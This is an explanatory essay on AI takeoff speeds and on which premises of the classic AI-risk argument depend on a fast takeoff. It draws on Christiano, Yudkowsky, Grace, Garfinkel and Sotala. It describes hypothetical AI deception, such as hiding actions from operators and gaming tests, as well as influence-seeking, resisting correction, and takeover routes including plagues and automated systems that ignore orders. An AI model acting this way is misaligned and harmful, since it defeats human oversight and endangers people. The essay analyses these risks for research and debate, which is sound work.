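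The large gap in ability between chimpanzees and humans seems to count against Christiano's view that AI progress will be gradual, as he admits. He answers that evolution wasn't selecting chimpanzees for science or technology, so a simple change that would have made them much better at both could go unmade for millions of years. The blogger Scott Alexander, in *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, compares this to a company that makes excellent products but has forgotten to set up a sales department, and whose sales go from almost nothing to millions when the chief executive notices. AI companies are looking for every change that makes their systems more useful, so Christiano wouldn't expect them to miss such a simple and valuable one.

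In Yudkowsky and Christiano's 2021 exchange, Yudkowsky replied with counterexamples. He asked which company had 95% of Jeff Bezos's ideas and is now worth a tenth as much as Amazon, and which cryptocurrency came a year before Bitcoin and handled a tenth of the transactions. AlphaGo, DeepMind's program for the board game Go, added little to existing AI techniques but broke the trend in playing strength. The comparison with chimpanzees shows that a fairly small change to a brain can bring competence in many new fields at once, whatever evolution was selecting for. If such changes exist, AI developers may come across one.

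AlphaGo is a more relevant example than Amazon, because playing strength is what its developers were trying to improve. Amazon's rivals are worth little partly because Amazon took their customers. This shows how unevenly rewards can be divided in a market, but it doesn't show that online shopping arrived in a jump.

Yudkowsky's forecast of ordinary economic growth until the end doesn't depend on a technical jump, because he expects bureaucracy to hold back any AI too weak to get around it. Perfect machine translation wouldn't remove the other barriers to trade, and an AI that could build houses would still need planning permission. The most advanced prototypes would be well ahead of anything on sale. What the AI does might also change suddenly. It would have reason to do nothing suspicious while it could hide only 95% of its actions from its operators, but might act once it could hide them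 all.

The two men therefore disagree less about the technology than their examples suggest. Christiano could be right that every system has a slightly worse predecessor, even if Yudkowsky is right that the predecessor comes a month earlier and hardly anyone uses it.

Evolution may not have been slow by this standard either. Alexander maps the 500 million years since animal life diversified onto the 66 years between the first AI conference and the debate. On that scale, the seven million years that separate humans from their chimpanzee-like ancestors become about one year. He calls the comparison very forced, and Christiano eventually persuades him that the chimpanzee analogy shouldn't carry much weight.

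### How often has technology jumped?

There are enough inventions for either side to find an analogy that supports its view. AI Impacts instead searched systematically for jumps. *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) reports on 37 technological trends. For each one, Grace and her colleagues extended the earlier trend forward and asked how many years of progress at the old pace a single event had produced.

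The pyramid of Djoser, for example, stood 62.5 metres tall. Before it, the world's tallest structures had taken about seven thousand years to go from 5 to 13 metres. The extra height equalled about 43,000 years of progress if the earlier trend was linear, or about 11,500 years if it was exponential, with a fixed percentage gain per century. Both figures are far above Grace's threshold of 100 years for a large discontinuity.

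She found ten events that clearly passed that threshold, and five more that were clearly worth between ten and a hundred years. Another 48 departed from the best-guess trend by at least ten years, but the trends were too ragged for this to mean much. Grace warns that some of the data are unreliable and that the method involves many judgements. Here are five of the ten large cases:

| Event | What jumped | Size of the jump | Likely reason |
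|---|---|---|---|
| *Great Eastern*, 19th century | Weight of ships | About 5 times any earlier ship | One engineer's ambition |
| Paris Gun, First World War | Altitude of a projectile | 1 mile to 25 miles | Germany wanted to frighten Parisians and accepted poor accuracy |
| First non-stop Atlantic flight, 1919 | Speed of crossing | About 4 times the fastest liner | Aircraft finally had the range |
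| Nuclear weapons, 1945 | Power relative to TNT | About 2 to 4,500 | A new source of energy, a critical mass and vast spending |
| A ceramic superconductor, 1987 | Highest working temperature | About 30 K to over 90 K | A new class of materials |

Transatlantic flight is perhaps the most useful case for thinking about AI. The Wright brothers' 1903 aircraft flew at about 30 miles per hour. If it could have crossed the Atlantic, it would have been only about six years ahead of the trend in ship speeds. It couldn't, so aircraft got faster for sixteen years without affecting the record for the fastest crossing. Once they could fly far enough to cross, the record jumped to reflect all of that progress at once. AI could likewise improve steadily at a job but remain useless for it until it became reliable enough to work unsupervised.

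People who follow the right trend can predict such a jump. Grace makes this point about intercontinental missiles, which have to travel very fast to cover the distance at all. Anyone tracking the speed of rockets could have predicted that the first ones able to cross an ocean would be much faster than aircraft.

Whether something counts as a jump also depends on the trend it is compared with. The *Great Eastern* was about 400 years ahead of an exponential trend in ship size. But warships had been growing along a hyperbola, a curve that reaches infinity at a definite date, and the ship was only 11 to 13 years ahead of that curve. If AI progress is already accelerating, a surprising new system may likewise be only slightly ahead of the trend.

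A large jump also doesn't have to matter much. The *Great Eastern* never filled its holds and lost money for years. The first Atlantic telegraph cable took 16 hours to send 98 words, so a ship was faster for anything over about 1,400 words, and the cable failed after about a month. Nuclear weapons are the frightening case because the jump was in explosive power, which was what their makers wanted. Christiano also regards them as the biggest exception to his rule.

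We can't use the study to estimate the odds of a jump in AI, because Grace was looking for jumps and didn't choose the 37 trends at random. She found no clear discontinuity with AlexNet, the image-recognition program that set off the boom in neural networks in 2012. Still, the ten large jumps she found show that the tendency Christiano describes has exceptions. Anyone who predicts that AI will be another exception needs a reason to expect it to jump as the atomic bomb did.

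### A new kind of AI

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who studies how the brain learns, offered such a reason in 2025. He doubts that large language models (LLMs), the systems behind today's chatbots, will ever become superintelligent. He expects superintelligence to come from an AI that learns more like the human brain does, using a method with a fairly simple core. If he is right, smooth progress in LLMs is weak evidence about how superintelligence will arrive.

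Byrnes thinks that once a brain-like system does anything impressive that LLMs can't, getting from there to superintelligence will take only 0 to 30 person-years of research. By his account, *AI 2027* puts that figure at millions of person-years. LLMs acquire many human skills early on by imitating human writing, but a brain-like system would have to learn from scratch, so most of the research would be done before anyone outside the project noticed the system.

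An obvious objection is that someone would already have found such a powerful method if it existed. Byrnes grants that profitable ideas rarely go unused, but some do. Travellers, for example, carried suitcases for a long time before anyone put wheels on them. He also argues that for takeoff to be slow, something has to stop an already impressive system from becoming superintelligent even after hundreds of person-years of experiments, and he can't see what that would be.

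The need for computing power could make the change less sudden. A critic who debated the essay with him argued that the first versions of a brain-like AI would probably be very inefficient, and might need a thousand times as much computation as a human brain uses in a lifetime to match top experts. In the critic's view, companies with huge data centres would still build them, well over a year before anyone could train a superintelligence on a gaming computer. These companies would also combine the new method with LLMs or train it on human writing, which would fill in some of the gap between the old technology and the new.

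The same critic used a later version of AlphaGo to estimate how quickly a system moves through the human range. In Go, ten times as much computation raised performance by roughly two to four standard deviations of human skill. Going from a skilled amateur to well beyond the world champion would take about 30 to 300 times as much. For AI that matches top human experts more generally, the critic expects only about 1.2 standard deviations per tenfold increase. If that rate held for the whole climb, it would take nearly 40,000 times as much computation, which a small project would struggle to get.

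Byrnes doesn't think imitation would help, because someone who repeated whatever they heard without first making sense of it would learn less than someone who didn't. Other participants argued about whether evolution shows that partial copies of the brain's method would be useful. Evolution works by small steps, so the method must consist of parts that were useful one at a time, which suggests that partial copies would be useful too. But engineers who copied a modern steam engine part by part might have nothing that ran until they fitted the last part, even though steam engines developed gradually.

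The dispute is hard to settle because Byrnes predicts few signs of the jump beforehand. He estimates that over 95% of people working on AI safety and governance think LLMs are on a continuous path to superintelligence. They could be right about everything they have measured and still be studying the wrong technology. But if LLMs automate much of AI research first, they will probably help to find the new method too. It would then arrive in a world already full of powerful AI, where many well-equipped laboratories would be ready to copy it.

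### What progress since 2024 looks like

Overall capability has followed a fairly steady trend. On the Epoch Capabilities Index, which the research organisation Epoch AI compiles from many benchmarks, the best score rose from 142.3 in December 2024 to 150 in August 2025 and 167 in September 2026 (Epoch, *AI capabilities progress has sped up* and *GPT-6 Astra*, September 2026). *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that progress became about 90% faster after April 2024, at around 15 points a year. Later scores have stayed close to this faster trend.

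METR's time horizons have also risen quickly without an obvious break. A model's time horizon is the length of task, in skilled human working time, that it completes half the time. In *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026), METR estimated GPT-5's time horizon at 214 minutes and the doubling time since 2024 at 89 days. A correction in March cut recent values by up to 20%, and later estimates by Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute put the doubling time at about four months. By May, Claude Mythos Preview had reached at least 16 hours. METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks, so its figures might not show a real jump beyond that point.

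Scores on one benchmark, ARC-AGI-3, did jump. It consists of interactive environments, all of which humans can solve. When the ARC Prize Foundation released it in March 2026, the best AI model scored 0.5%. Claude Opus 5 scored 30% in July, and GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on 3 September, as the foundation reported in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (September 2026). The rise took less than six months, while Epoch's index stayed on trend.

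A simple model shows how both can happen. Suppose a task has fifty steps, and one mistake anywhere ruins it. If developers keep halving the chance of a mistake per step, the success rate does this:

| Chance of a mistake at each step | Chance of completing the task |
|---|---|
| 10% | 0.5% |
| 5% | 8% |
| 2.5% | 28% |
| 1.25% | 53% |
| 0.6% | 73% |

The left-hand column improves at a constant rate, while the right-hand column goes from hopeless to fairly good in four steps. ARC-AGI-3 doesn't work exactly like this, but small mistakes do lower scores sharply on many hard tasks. Designers also tend to choose tasks that current models fail, so scores start at the bottom, and developers then work on the weakness the test exposed. An index averages over many benchmarks whose scores jump at different times, which smooths out the individual jumps.

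The software around a model also affects its score. With no change to the model itself, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% in the foundation's standard set-up and, on the same day, 99.9% in one that included features OpenAI designed to manage the model's context.

The left-hand column fits Christiano's view, and the right-hand column fits Yudkowsky's. In the 2011 debate, Yudkowsky remarked that dialling 90% of his phone number correctly doesn't get you 90% of Eliezer Yudkowsky. If seizing power is a long task in which any mistake means failure, an AI's chance of success could rise suddenly even while its general ability improved gradually. But anyone who had been measuring its rate of mistakes could have predicted the rise.

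These measurements also come from before the period in dispute. World output hasn't yet doubled in four years, let alone in one, and no AI has taken over AI research from people. Christiano expected a steady approach to human level, but seeing one doesn't rule out a threshold further on.

### How far ahead is the leader?

Recent evidence fits the single-project claim less well, because the leading developer has usually been ahead by only weeks or months. On 7 September 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra tied for first place with 53 points on a general index of model ability, according to *Announcing the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index v4.3*. By the end of the month, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 led with 58. On ARC-AGI-3, Anthropic's July score stood for about six weeks before OpenAI doubled it.

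This is closer to Hanson's picture than to Yudkowsky's. The companies keep many of their methods secret, but they hire from the same pool of people, read the same papers and can study each other's products. So far, no insight has given any of them a lasting lead.

Public releases may understate the lead, though. In September 2026 Reuters reported that OpenAI had shelved the release of GPT-6.1 Astra after internal safety tests, and outsiders can't easily tell how such a model compares with whatever OpenAI's rivals are holding back. Projects could also become more secretive. Hanson conceded in 2011 that a country in a total war would be wise to keep a technology to itself if the technology had strong military uses and few other uses.

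A small lead in time could also become a large lead in capability. Suppose one company is two months ahead of its nearest rival, and both follow the same curve. At 15 index points a year, the gap between them is 2.5 points, which customers would hardly notice. If automated research makes progress ten times as fast, the same two-month lead becomes a gap of 25 points, slightly more than the distance from GPT-4 to GPT-5. The leader would keep that advantage for as long as progress stayed that fast and its rival couldn't copy its work.

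So a fast enough takeoff could produce a clear leader without any discontinuity, but the lead might not be decisive. GPT-5 was much better than GPT-4, but it couldn't have taken over a world in which everyone else had GPT-4. An equal gap between two systems far above human level might matter much more. We can't tell from the index, because nobody has tested it on such systems.

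## Which steps of the classic argument depend on a fast takeoff?

For a decisive lead to end human control, the leading system must also have goals that conflict with ours, and its makers must fail to correct them in time. Bostrom argued for all of this in *Superintelligence*, and Yudkowsky argued for much of it in his essays. Researchers often call their combined case the classic argument for AI risk.

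Ben Garfinkel, a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, entered the field after reading Bostrom's book and later became one of the argument's most careful critics. He outlined it in an interview that Lempel, Wiblin and Harris (2020) published as *Ben Garfinkel on scrutinising classic AI risk arguments*. With some steps filled in from Bostrom's work, the argument runs roughly like this:

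1. *Superintelligence.* People will build an AI of about human level, and it or its successors will become superintelligent.
2. *Orthogonality.* Almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal, so high intelligence doesn't guarantee good goals.
3. *Wrong goals.* What people want is complicated and hard to state, so the system's goals will probably differ from the ones its makers intended.
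4. *Instrumental convergence.* Most final goals give a capable agent reasons to protect itself and to seek resources and power.
5. *Decisive strategic advantage.* The first superintelligence will be so far ahead that it can take control of the world.
6. *No trial and error.* Its makers won't be able to fix wrong goals by building a system, watching it fail and trying again.
7. *Treacherous turn.* The system will behave well while it is weak and act against its makers once it is strong enough to succeed.

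If all seven are true, the first superintelligence will probably take permanent control of the future and use it for something that nobody wanted.

None of the premises is about how long takeoff lasts or whether it departs from a trend. Claims about takeoff serve only as reasons to believe some of the premises. We can find out which ones by imagining a slow takeoff, a smooth one, or one with several projects close together, and asking whether each premise becomes harder to believe.

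### The premises about goals

A final goal is something an agent wants for its own sake, and an instrumental goal is something it wants as a means to something else. In *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), Bostrom argued that, with some caveats, an agent of almost any intelligence could have "more or less any final goal". He called this the orthogonality thesis because he pictured intelligence and goals as two axes at right angles, so that a mind's position on one doesn't fix its position on the other.

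The thesis answers the common objection that a machine clever enough to turn the world into paperclips would also be clever enough to know that nobody wanted this. The machine might well know, but if it cares only about paperclips, the knowledge gives it no reason to stop. Garfinkel, who rejects much of the classic argument, accepts this reply.

*Bostrom on Superintelligence 1* (2014), a philosophical commentary on Bostrom's book, emphasizes the words "could be" in his supposition that a superintelligence could be programmed with final goals that stay fixed and override everything else. This is a claim about which machines are possible, so it doesn't depend on how quickly anyone builds them. It removes one reason for confidence, but it doesn't show that anyone is likely to build a superintelligence with bad goals.

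Instrumental convergence is closer to a prediction. Bostrom argued that sufficiently intelligent agents with any of a wide range of final goals will pursue similar intermediate goals, such as staying in existence, keeping their present goals, becoming more intelligent and acquiring resources. For example, an AI whose only goal is to maximise a factory's output of paperclips could make more of them with more money and metal, and the factory would make fewer if its owners switched the AI off or gave it a different goal. The AI therefore has a reason to gain power over the owners, even if it is not hostile to them.

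An AI that took fifty years to become superintelligent would have the same reasons to defy its owners as one that took a weekend. Whether it acted on them would depend partly on how strong it was, because a weak system would probably lose, but not on how it became strong.

Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne doubt that these reasons lead all the way to human extinction, and they consider it unsettled exactly how strong such arguments are. They compare an AI to a state that seeks power without destroying all its competitors, perhaps because it cares at least a little about their people. This is a good reply to a prediction of extinction, but the strong case for alignment research concerns the permanent loss of human control, and a conquered country has lost control even if everyone in it survives.

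The premise that AI will become superintelligent doesn't depend on a fast takeoff either. *The Problem*, an online essay about the danger of superintelligence, bases its case for this premise on hardware. Transistors can switch at least ten million times faster than neurons fire, and computers can have far more working memory than a brain. The essay concludes that once AI can do everything the smartest people can, it should greatly outperform them. Speed and memory may not be enough to make a mind better at everything, but the argument works equally well whether takeoff lasts two weeks or twenty years.

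The remaining premise is that the system's goals will be wrong. Bostrom described how a single-minded machine might carry out harmless-sounding commands, such as making people happy, with terrible results. Whether real AI systems will make mistakes like these depends on how people train them. A slow takeoff would give developers more time to notice the mistakes, but it wouldn't make human wishes any easier to specify.

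### The premises that a takeoff supports

In 2019 Tom Adamczewski, who had also worked at the Future of Humanity Institute, argued in *A shift in arguments for AI risk* that *Superintelligence* relies on a discontinuous jump in the capabilities of one AI system. He considered the jump crucial to the other three premises: that a single system could gain a decisive strategic advantage, that people can't solve alignment by trial and error, and that a treacherous turn is likely.

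A jump would help one system gain a decisive advantage. If the system went from ordinary to superintelligent overnight, every rival would be behind by the whole size of the jump. But a short, smooth takeoff can have the same effect. If takeoff lasts a week and begins at the leading project a month before it begins anywhere else, the leader will be superintelligent about three weeks before its nearest rival's takeoff begins.

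If takeoff lasts years, the leader needs some other advantage. The 2020 essay *Will AI undergo discontinuous progress?* quotes a scenario in which the leading AI companies stop publishing their discoveries but keep using everyone else's. One company is a year ahead, but spying and leaks cut its lead to six months. By then innovation is so fast that six months brings as much progress as 15 to 150 years did during the Industrial Revolution. The scenario's author thinks it reasonably likely, though perhaps not probable, that such a leader could take over the world.

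So a decisive advantage requires one project to be far ahead in capability, which could happen without a discontinuity. Humans might also lose control without any single project winning. In *AMA or discuss my 80K podcast episode*, a Q&A held after the interview came out, someone asked Garfinkel about a world with several badly misaligned AIs. He replied that he wouldn't count on them to balance each other out, just as endangered gorillas shouldn't count on warring human communities to do so.

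Trial and error works only if an early system reveals the fault, people survive the failure, they have time to find a repair, and the repair also works on later systems. A discontinuity could prevent early systems from revealing the fault, or make a repair designed for one generation useless for the next. A short takeoff could leave no time for repairs even if every failure is informative.

For example, suppose a fault first appears eighteen months before AI becomes capable of taking over. If each attempt to repair it takes six months, developers get three attempts. If the same smooth progress takes three months instead, they don't have time to finish one. AI tools might speed up the repairs as well, which is one of Garfinkel's reasons for optimism. Whether developers have enough time then depends on whether safety research speeds up as much as everything else.

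Trial and error might also fail for a reason that has little to do with takeoff. A reader in Garfinkel's question-and-answer session suggested that being the most powerful agent on Earth is fundamentally different from any situation developers could create in training. A system's first chance to seize control would then be new to it, even if its abilities had grown smoothly for decades. Garfinkel answered that, with continuous progress, developers wouldn't depend on one all-important training run. They would do countless runs over many years, in many fields, with systems of intermediate ability, so they would have many chances to notice serious problems with their methods.

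In the treacherous turn, an AI's motive to deceive doesn't depend on how fast takeoff is. Any system that has the wrong goals, and understands that its makers would change them if they knew, has a reason to hide them. But the classic argument also needs the deception to succeed before anyone has learned to look for it, and Garfinkel thinks gradual progress makes a large difference to whether that happens.

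Garfinkel expects clumsy deception to come before skilful deception. In an early and fairly innocent example, a robotic gripper being trained in simulation learned to put itself between the camera and an object so that it seemed to be touching it. Even if AIs got away with deception 90% of the time, he argued, people would catch some of them once enough systems were in use. If a hundred systems each try it once, and their chances are independent, the probability that none is caught is $0.9^{100}$, or about 1 in 38,000.

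That calculation assumes the systems make the attempt when their chance of success is only 90%. If they wait until it is 99.9%, the probability that all hundred go undetected is about 90%. Lempel asked in the interview whether AIs might not start lying until they could do it with high confidence. Garfinkel doubted it. He pointed out that children lie all the time even though adults often catch them, and he imagined that nobody gets good at lying without practice.

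It is unclear whether an AI would need such practice. It might learn about deception from human writing, or become good at judging its chances before it was good at anything more dangerous. Either way, it would skip the clumsy stage even in a gradual takeoff. In a discontinuous takeoff, the first system clever enough to try deception might already be clever enough to succeed, even without either advantage.

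The following table gives the results of the test.

| Premise | Does it need a short takeoff or a jump? | Does it need one project far ahead? |
|---|---|---|
| Superintelligence | No | No |
| Orthogonality | No | No |
| Wrong goals | No | No |
| Instrumental convergence | No | No |
| Decisive strategic advantage | Usually one or the other, but secrecy might do instead | Yes |
| No trial and error | Either makes it much more likely | No, though fewer systems in use would mean fewer failures to learn from |
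| Treacherous turn | The motive doesn't, but either makes success more likely | No |

Adamczewski chose the right three premises, but calling discontinuity "crucial" to them is too strong. A smooth takeoff over a few weeks would support all three almost as well as a jump. But if takeoff lasts decades and many projects advance together, all three lose most of the support Bostrom gives them. The remaining four premises would then describe a powerful system with the wrong goals and a motive to seek control, but they would not show that it could get control or that people would fail to correct it first.

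### Garfinkel's objections

Garfinkel's main complaint about the classic argument's takeoff story is that it takes for granted what he calls a "brain in a box", a phrase he borrowed from Yudkowsky. In this scenario, AI does little except narrow jobs such as recognising images until, within perhaps a day or a month, somebody has one system that matches a person at almost everything. Bostrom and others discuss at length what would happen next, but Garfinkel found much less about why such a system would arrive this way. As far as he remembered, *Superintelligence* didn't address the question directly.

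He thinks it more likely that AI will take over more tasks each year while individual systems gradually become more general. By the time one system can do everything a person can, it will probably be far better than people at most things, and many other powerful systems will exist alongside it. He put the chance of a jump like the one in the classic argument at under 10%, though he called the number somewhat made up.

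Garfinkel's objection is mostly to how suddenly change would speed up, rather than how fast it would become. He gave at least a one-in-three chance that the world will eventually change radically faster than it does now, just as it now changes radically faster than it did a few centuries ago. If that happens, he thought there was less than a 5% chance that the shift to the faster pace would take two years or less.

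He also criticises the premise that AI will have the wrong goals. Classic presentations often describe two separate projects, one to make AI more intelligent and another to work out which goals to give it, and warn of disaster unless the second finishes first. Yudkowsky, for example, has asked how to get a superintelligence to put a strawberry on a plate without blowing up the world.

Garfinkel thinks goals and abilities usually develop together. In a simple thermostat, a metal strip expands as it warms and cuts off the current at a certain temperature. The strip makes the thermostat act as if it wanted a steady temperature and lets it keep one. Suppose, similarly, that developers train a simulated cleaning robot by rewarding it for removing dust. The robot may throw away dusty valuables and tear open cushions to reach the dust inside. To make a robot that people would call a capable cleaner,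 the developers need a better way to teach it what people care about, and finding one is alignment research.

This weakens the idea of a deadline, since companies can't finish many useful products until they have made some progress on alignment. But they might make enough progress to sell a system without making it safe. Garfinkel gives the example, taken from Christiano, of an AI that plans cities. Its plans might look sensible to everyone who checks them but have harmful consequences that are hard to see. Garfinkel calls this situation an "unhappy valley", and it could arise in a gradual takeoff as well as a sudden one.

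Garfinkel's third objection is to the way people use instrumental convergence. The premise is about what follows from most possible goals, so you can use it to predict how real AI systems will behave only if you assume their goals will resemble a random sample of the possible ones. But engineers don't choose designs at random. If a plane has a hundred windows that can each be open or closed, only one of about $10^{30}$ combinations has them all closed, yet it would be foolish to predict that airlines will fly with their windows open. AI developers likewise choose training methods and keep or discard systems according to how they behave. If that process strongly favours harmless systems, it won't matter much that most possible systems are dangerous.

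The best-known reply is that developers reward a system's behaviour but don't directly choose the goal that produces it. Researchers at MIRI and elsewhere have suggested that a system might acquire a goal that leads to the right behaviour in training but to different behaviour in a new environment. They call this mesa-optimisation and compare it with human evolution. Natural selection favoured people who passed on their genes, but it gave them desires for things like food and sex rather than a desire to pass on genes, and in the modern world many people use contraception.

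Garfinkel answers that more training in more varied environments might remove the difference between the goal that developers want and the one the system acquires, and that if progress is gradual, people should see harmless cases before any catastrophic one. He can criticise the other premises without assuming a gradual takeoff, but his second answer relies on one. He accepts that the faster and more discontinuous progress is, the weaker his reassurances become.

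Garfinkel told Lempel and colleagues that, after working through all this, his estimate of the chance of an existential catastrophe from an AI safety failure had fallen roughly tenfold. In the later question-and-answer session, he put the chance that AI causes an existential catastrophe within the next century at 0.1% to 1%. He believed this was more than enough to "justify a lot of work and concern", and still ranked AI safety and AI governance as high-priority research areas.

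He is more cautious about how people should choose careers. He thinks alignment is a good choice for a machine-learning researcher who cares about the long-term future. But he would be uncomfortable urging someone drawn to biology, who could work on preventing pandemics, to switch to AI. This is compatible with the strong case, which doesn't require alignment research to be far more important than everything else.

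His remaining concern rests on a very general argument. AI already has some safety problems, future systems will probably be extremely powerful, and the danger may grow with their power. He admits that nobody has worked out this argument in as much detail as the classic one, and he would want better arguments before encouraging large numbers of people to change careers.

### Have the arguments really changed?

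Adamczewski called his essay *A shift in arguments for AI risk* because several prominent researchers had stopped relying on a jump. He names Christiano and Katja Grace, who still regard misalignment as the source of the danger but think that human values could gradually lose their influence over the future. William MacAskill went further in a podcast interview, suggesting that the newer arguments have little in common with the older ones except the conclusion that AI is an existential risk.

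If that is true, it is a reason for suspicion. People who give up their reasons for a belief but keep the belief may have found better reasons, or they may be trying to avoid changing their minds.

*Will AI undergo discontinuous progress?* replies that the change is smaller than it looks, because Christiano still accepts the older argument from self-improvement. In an interview, Christiano said alignment researchers roughly agree that progress will already have exploded by the time human-level AI exists. They mainly disagree about the extent to which weaker AI will have changed the world before then.

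According to the essay, the old arguments show that human-level AI would be enough for very fast progress, and they support a fast, continuous takeoff as well as a discontinuous one. Researchers have become less confident that self-improvement will go from impossible to possible all at once, but they haven't abandoned the idea. The essay adds that, on Christiano's view too, a superhuman AI dropped into a world with no other AI would rapidly improve itself.

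This is a good answer to MacAskill, because it shows that the older and newer arguments share their account of self-improvement as well as their conclusion. It is a weaker answer to Adamczewski, because the example assumes a world without other AI, where the new system has no rivals and nobody has had earlier systems to learn from. Gradual progress would remove both conditions. The essay largely accepts this. It grants that with continuous progress there has to be a specific reason for one project to get far ahead. It also grants that people could use less advanced AI to supervise more advanced AI, though this would probably fail if the jump in capability were large.

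People who were in the field at the time also disagree about how far opinions moved. Garfinkel remembered a time when many people concerned about the long-term future expected AI to arrive suddenly and soon, and some wondered whether a student starting a machine learning doctorate would finish too late to help. He thought their views had changed a lot by 2020. Another participant in the discussion said this mostly didn't match his experience. In 2017, before Christiano published his 2018 argument for gradual takeoff, he had heard people at leading organisations say that the "Bostrom/Yudkowsky model of AI risk" had been replaced. In his experience, few people had changed their minds, but new people with different views had joined them.

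If the newcomers held different views from the start, they didn't adopt new arguments to rescue an old conclusion. But this doesn't settle whether their arguments are good. Garfinkel noticed that many of the points for gradual progress could have appeared a decade earlier, and some had. He suspected that people had deferred too much to supposed experts, each assuming somebody else had checked the reasoning.

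Garfinkel compares his criticisms to finding a false assumption and some missing steps in a published mathematical proof. The proof no longer establishes the theorem, but the theorem may still be true, and someone may be able to prove it without that assumption. Similarly, if takeoff is slow, smooth and shared among many projects, Bostrom's argument for catastrophe loses three of its premises, or at least his best reasons for believing them. That would show that one argument for the strong case needs something like the Bostrom–Yudkowsky model, but not that every argument does, because an argument that starts from gradual progress would be unaffected.

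## Could misaligned AI take control if progress were gradual?

Paul Christiano expects gradual progress but still fears that people will lose control of the future. His *What failure looks like* (2019) describes two ways this could happen, both beginning in a world where companies and governments already use AI widely. Christiano rejects the popular image of a malicious AI that surprises its creators and quickly overpowers everyone else.

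### Getting what you measure

Some goals are much easier to measure than others. If you want Bob to vote for Alice, you can try different messages and keep the ones that work. If you want to help Bob decide whether Alice deserves his vote, trial and error won't do, because no quick measurement tells you whether you helped. Machine learning is trial and error on a huge scale, so it makes the measurable goals far easier to achieve and does much less for the others. Christiano expects this to lead to trouble in roughly the following way:

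1. Companies and governments train AIs on measurable stand-ins for what they want, such as profit or the number of reported crimes. The AIs soon do better at these than human planners.
2. The stand-ins come apart from the real aims. Companies increase profits by manipulating customers and capturing regulators. Police forces reduce complaints by suppressing them.
3. People notice, improve the measures and ban the worst abuses. For a while this works.
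4. The system becomes too complicated for people to repair, so they hand the repairs to AIs as well, and train those AIs on measurable goals too.
5. Large reforms now meet resistance from millions of systems whose goals the reforms would frustrate. Any country that slows down falls behind economically and militarily.

There may never be a moment when everyone agrees that things have gone wrong. People would get richer for a time, and the early stages would look much like ordinary corporate lobbying. In an interview for the podcast AXRP (2021), Christiano compared the situation to delegating all the world's work to 100 billion new employees. Eventually people couldn't reverse the decision, because AIs would be doing almost everything in the world and wouldn't want it reversed.

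This scenario requires both misalignment and competition. If the AIs were aligned, competition would push people to use AIs that really served them. A country that faced no competition could switch its AIs off if it disliked the results, and accept being a little poorer.

### Systems that seek influence

Christiano's second scenario depends more on misalignment. Training tries an enormous number of variations on a system and keeps those that score well. If one of them aims to increase its own influence and understands its situation, it will score well too, because a high score gets it deployed.

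Christiano doesn't know how often this would happen. Training changes a successful system a little at a time, so the system might learn roughly the right goal before it is clever enough for influence-seeking to raise its score. But if its grasp of the goal is still imperfect when it becomes that clever, a little more influence-seeking could help as much as a better grasp of the goal would. He thinks it very plausible that developers would get influence-seeking systems by default, and possible, though less likely, that they would get them almost every time even if they made a concerted effort to avoid them.

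At first, such systems would earn money for their owners and give sensible advice. Developers who tested for good behaviour would partly be selecting for systems that were good at passing the tests. Meanwhile, society would come to depend so heavily on automation that it couldn't recover if many systems failed together.

At that point, an influence-seeking system can gain more from the aftermath of a collapse than from continuing to behave. A war, a natural disaster or a serious cyberattack might trigger the collapse. A few systems would stop doing their jobs, which would worsen the crisis and cause others to fail. People can rebuild after an ordinary disaster, but here they would have to do it alongside powerful systems that they couldn't get rid of. AI systems could also take control without violence. For example, a general might give an order and find that the army's automated systems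 ignore it.

So the loss of control could be sudden even if AI capability had risen smoothly for decades, because it would happen when society's dependence on AI crossed a threshold. Christiano still regards a fast takeoff as an important risk factor. If takeoff were fast enough, he would expect the same problems to arise inside one laboratory instead of across the world. But he is "scared even if we have several years".

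### Taking over without superintelligence

In both of Christiano's stories, people have chosen to put AIs in charge of things. The AI researcher Kaj Sotala has asked what an AI would need to take control by force. Sotala (2016) argues in *Decisive Strategic Advantage without a Hard Takeoff (part 1)* that a hard takeoff would be enough but isn't necessary. The AI needs one offensive ability that beats human defences, and a way to keep itself running afterwards.

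His example is an AI that is very good at biological warfare and moderately good at logistics and manufacturing. It releases plagues that wreck human society, then uses drone factories it bought legally to take over what is left. Attackers often have an advantage because defenders have to stop every attack. A small lead in one ability might therefore be enough to take control, even if self-improvement soon ran into diminishing returns.

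An AI's goals affect how much ability it needs to take control. A system that cares only about calculating digits of pi could use a plague, but one that wants the people now alive to be happy would need a subtler method. Neither could safely kill the people who run its power stations until it could run the stations itself.

That last condition would be hard to meet today, because keeping data centres going without people means mining, making chips and repairing power lines, which takes more than "moderate" skill at manufacturing. But as Vadim Kosoy pointed out in a comment on the post, infrastructure will become more automated as technology advances. Gradual progress therefore makes this route easier over time, though it also gives people longer to prepare.

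Sotala called abilities of this sort "crucial capabilities" and wrote in his chapter *Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk* that they could appear anywhere between narrow AI and superintelligence. His pre-publication summary, *Some conceptual highlights from “Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk”* (Sotala, 2018), combines them with other conditions to produce several scenarios. In one, many weak AIs rebel early, despite expecting to fail, because each fears that a stronger rival will move first. They do terrible damage before people contain them. Sotala would count a system able to kill ten million people as having a "major" strategic advantage, which falls short of a decisive one. Such a rebellion wouldn't end human control by itself, but the disorder could make a later one more likely to succeed.

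In another scenario, Google takes strategic advice from an AI. The advice is always good, so nobody wants to risk their job by going against it, and Google ends up dominating the world without the AI ever escaping. *Artificial Intelligence*, a philosophical survey by Bales, D'Alessandro and Kirk-Giannini of the arguments that AI could cause catastrophe, also lists voluntary handovers as a source of AI power. Another source it lists is numbers, since software is easy to copy and a large population of cooperating AIs could be powerful even if none of them was a genius. Neither requires an intelligence explosion, which the survey treats as a separate argument.

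Sotala (2016), in *Disjunctive AI risk scenarios*, argues more broadly that these risks are *disjunctive*, meaning that any one of several routes would be enough. Sotala counts three sudden routes to a decisive advantage and one gradual one, and concludes that people have to deal with all of them. If four independent routes each had a 10% chance of leading to disaster, the chance that at least one did would be $1 - 0.9^4$, or about 34%. But the routes aren't independent, because most require an AI with the wrong goals, and an AI with the right goals wouldn't take any of them. This is a good argument for alignment research in particular, since better containment or better vaccines would block only some of the routes.

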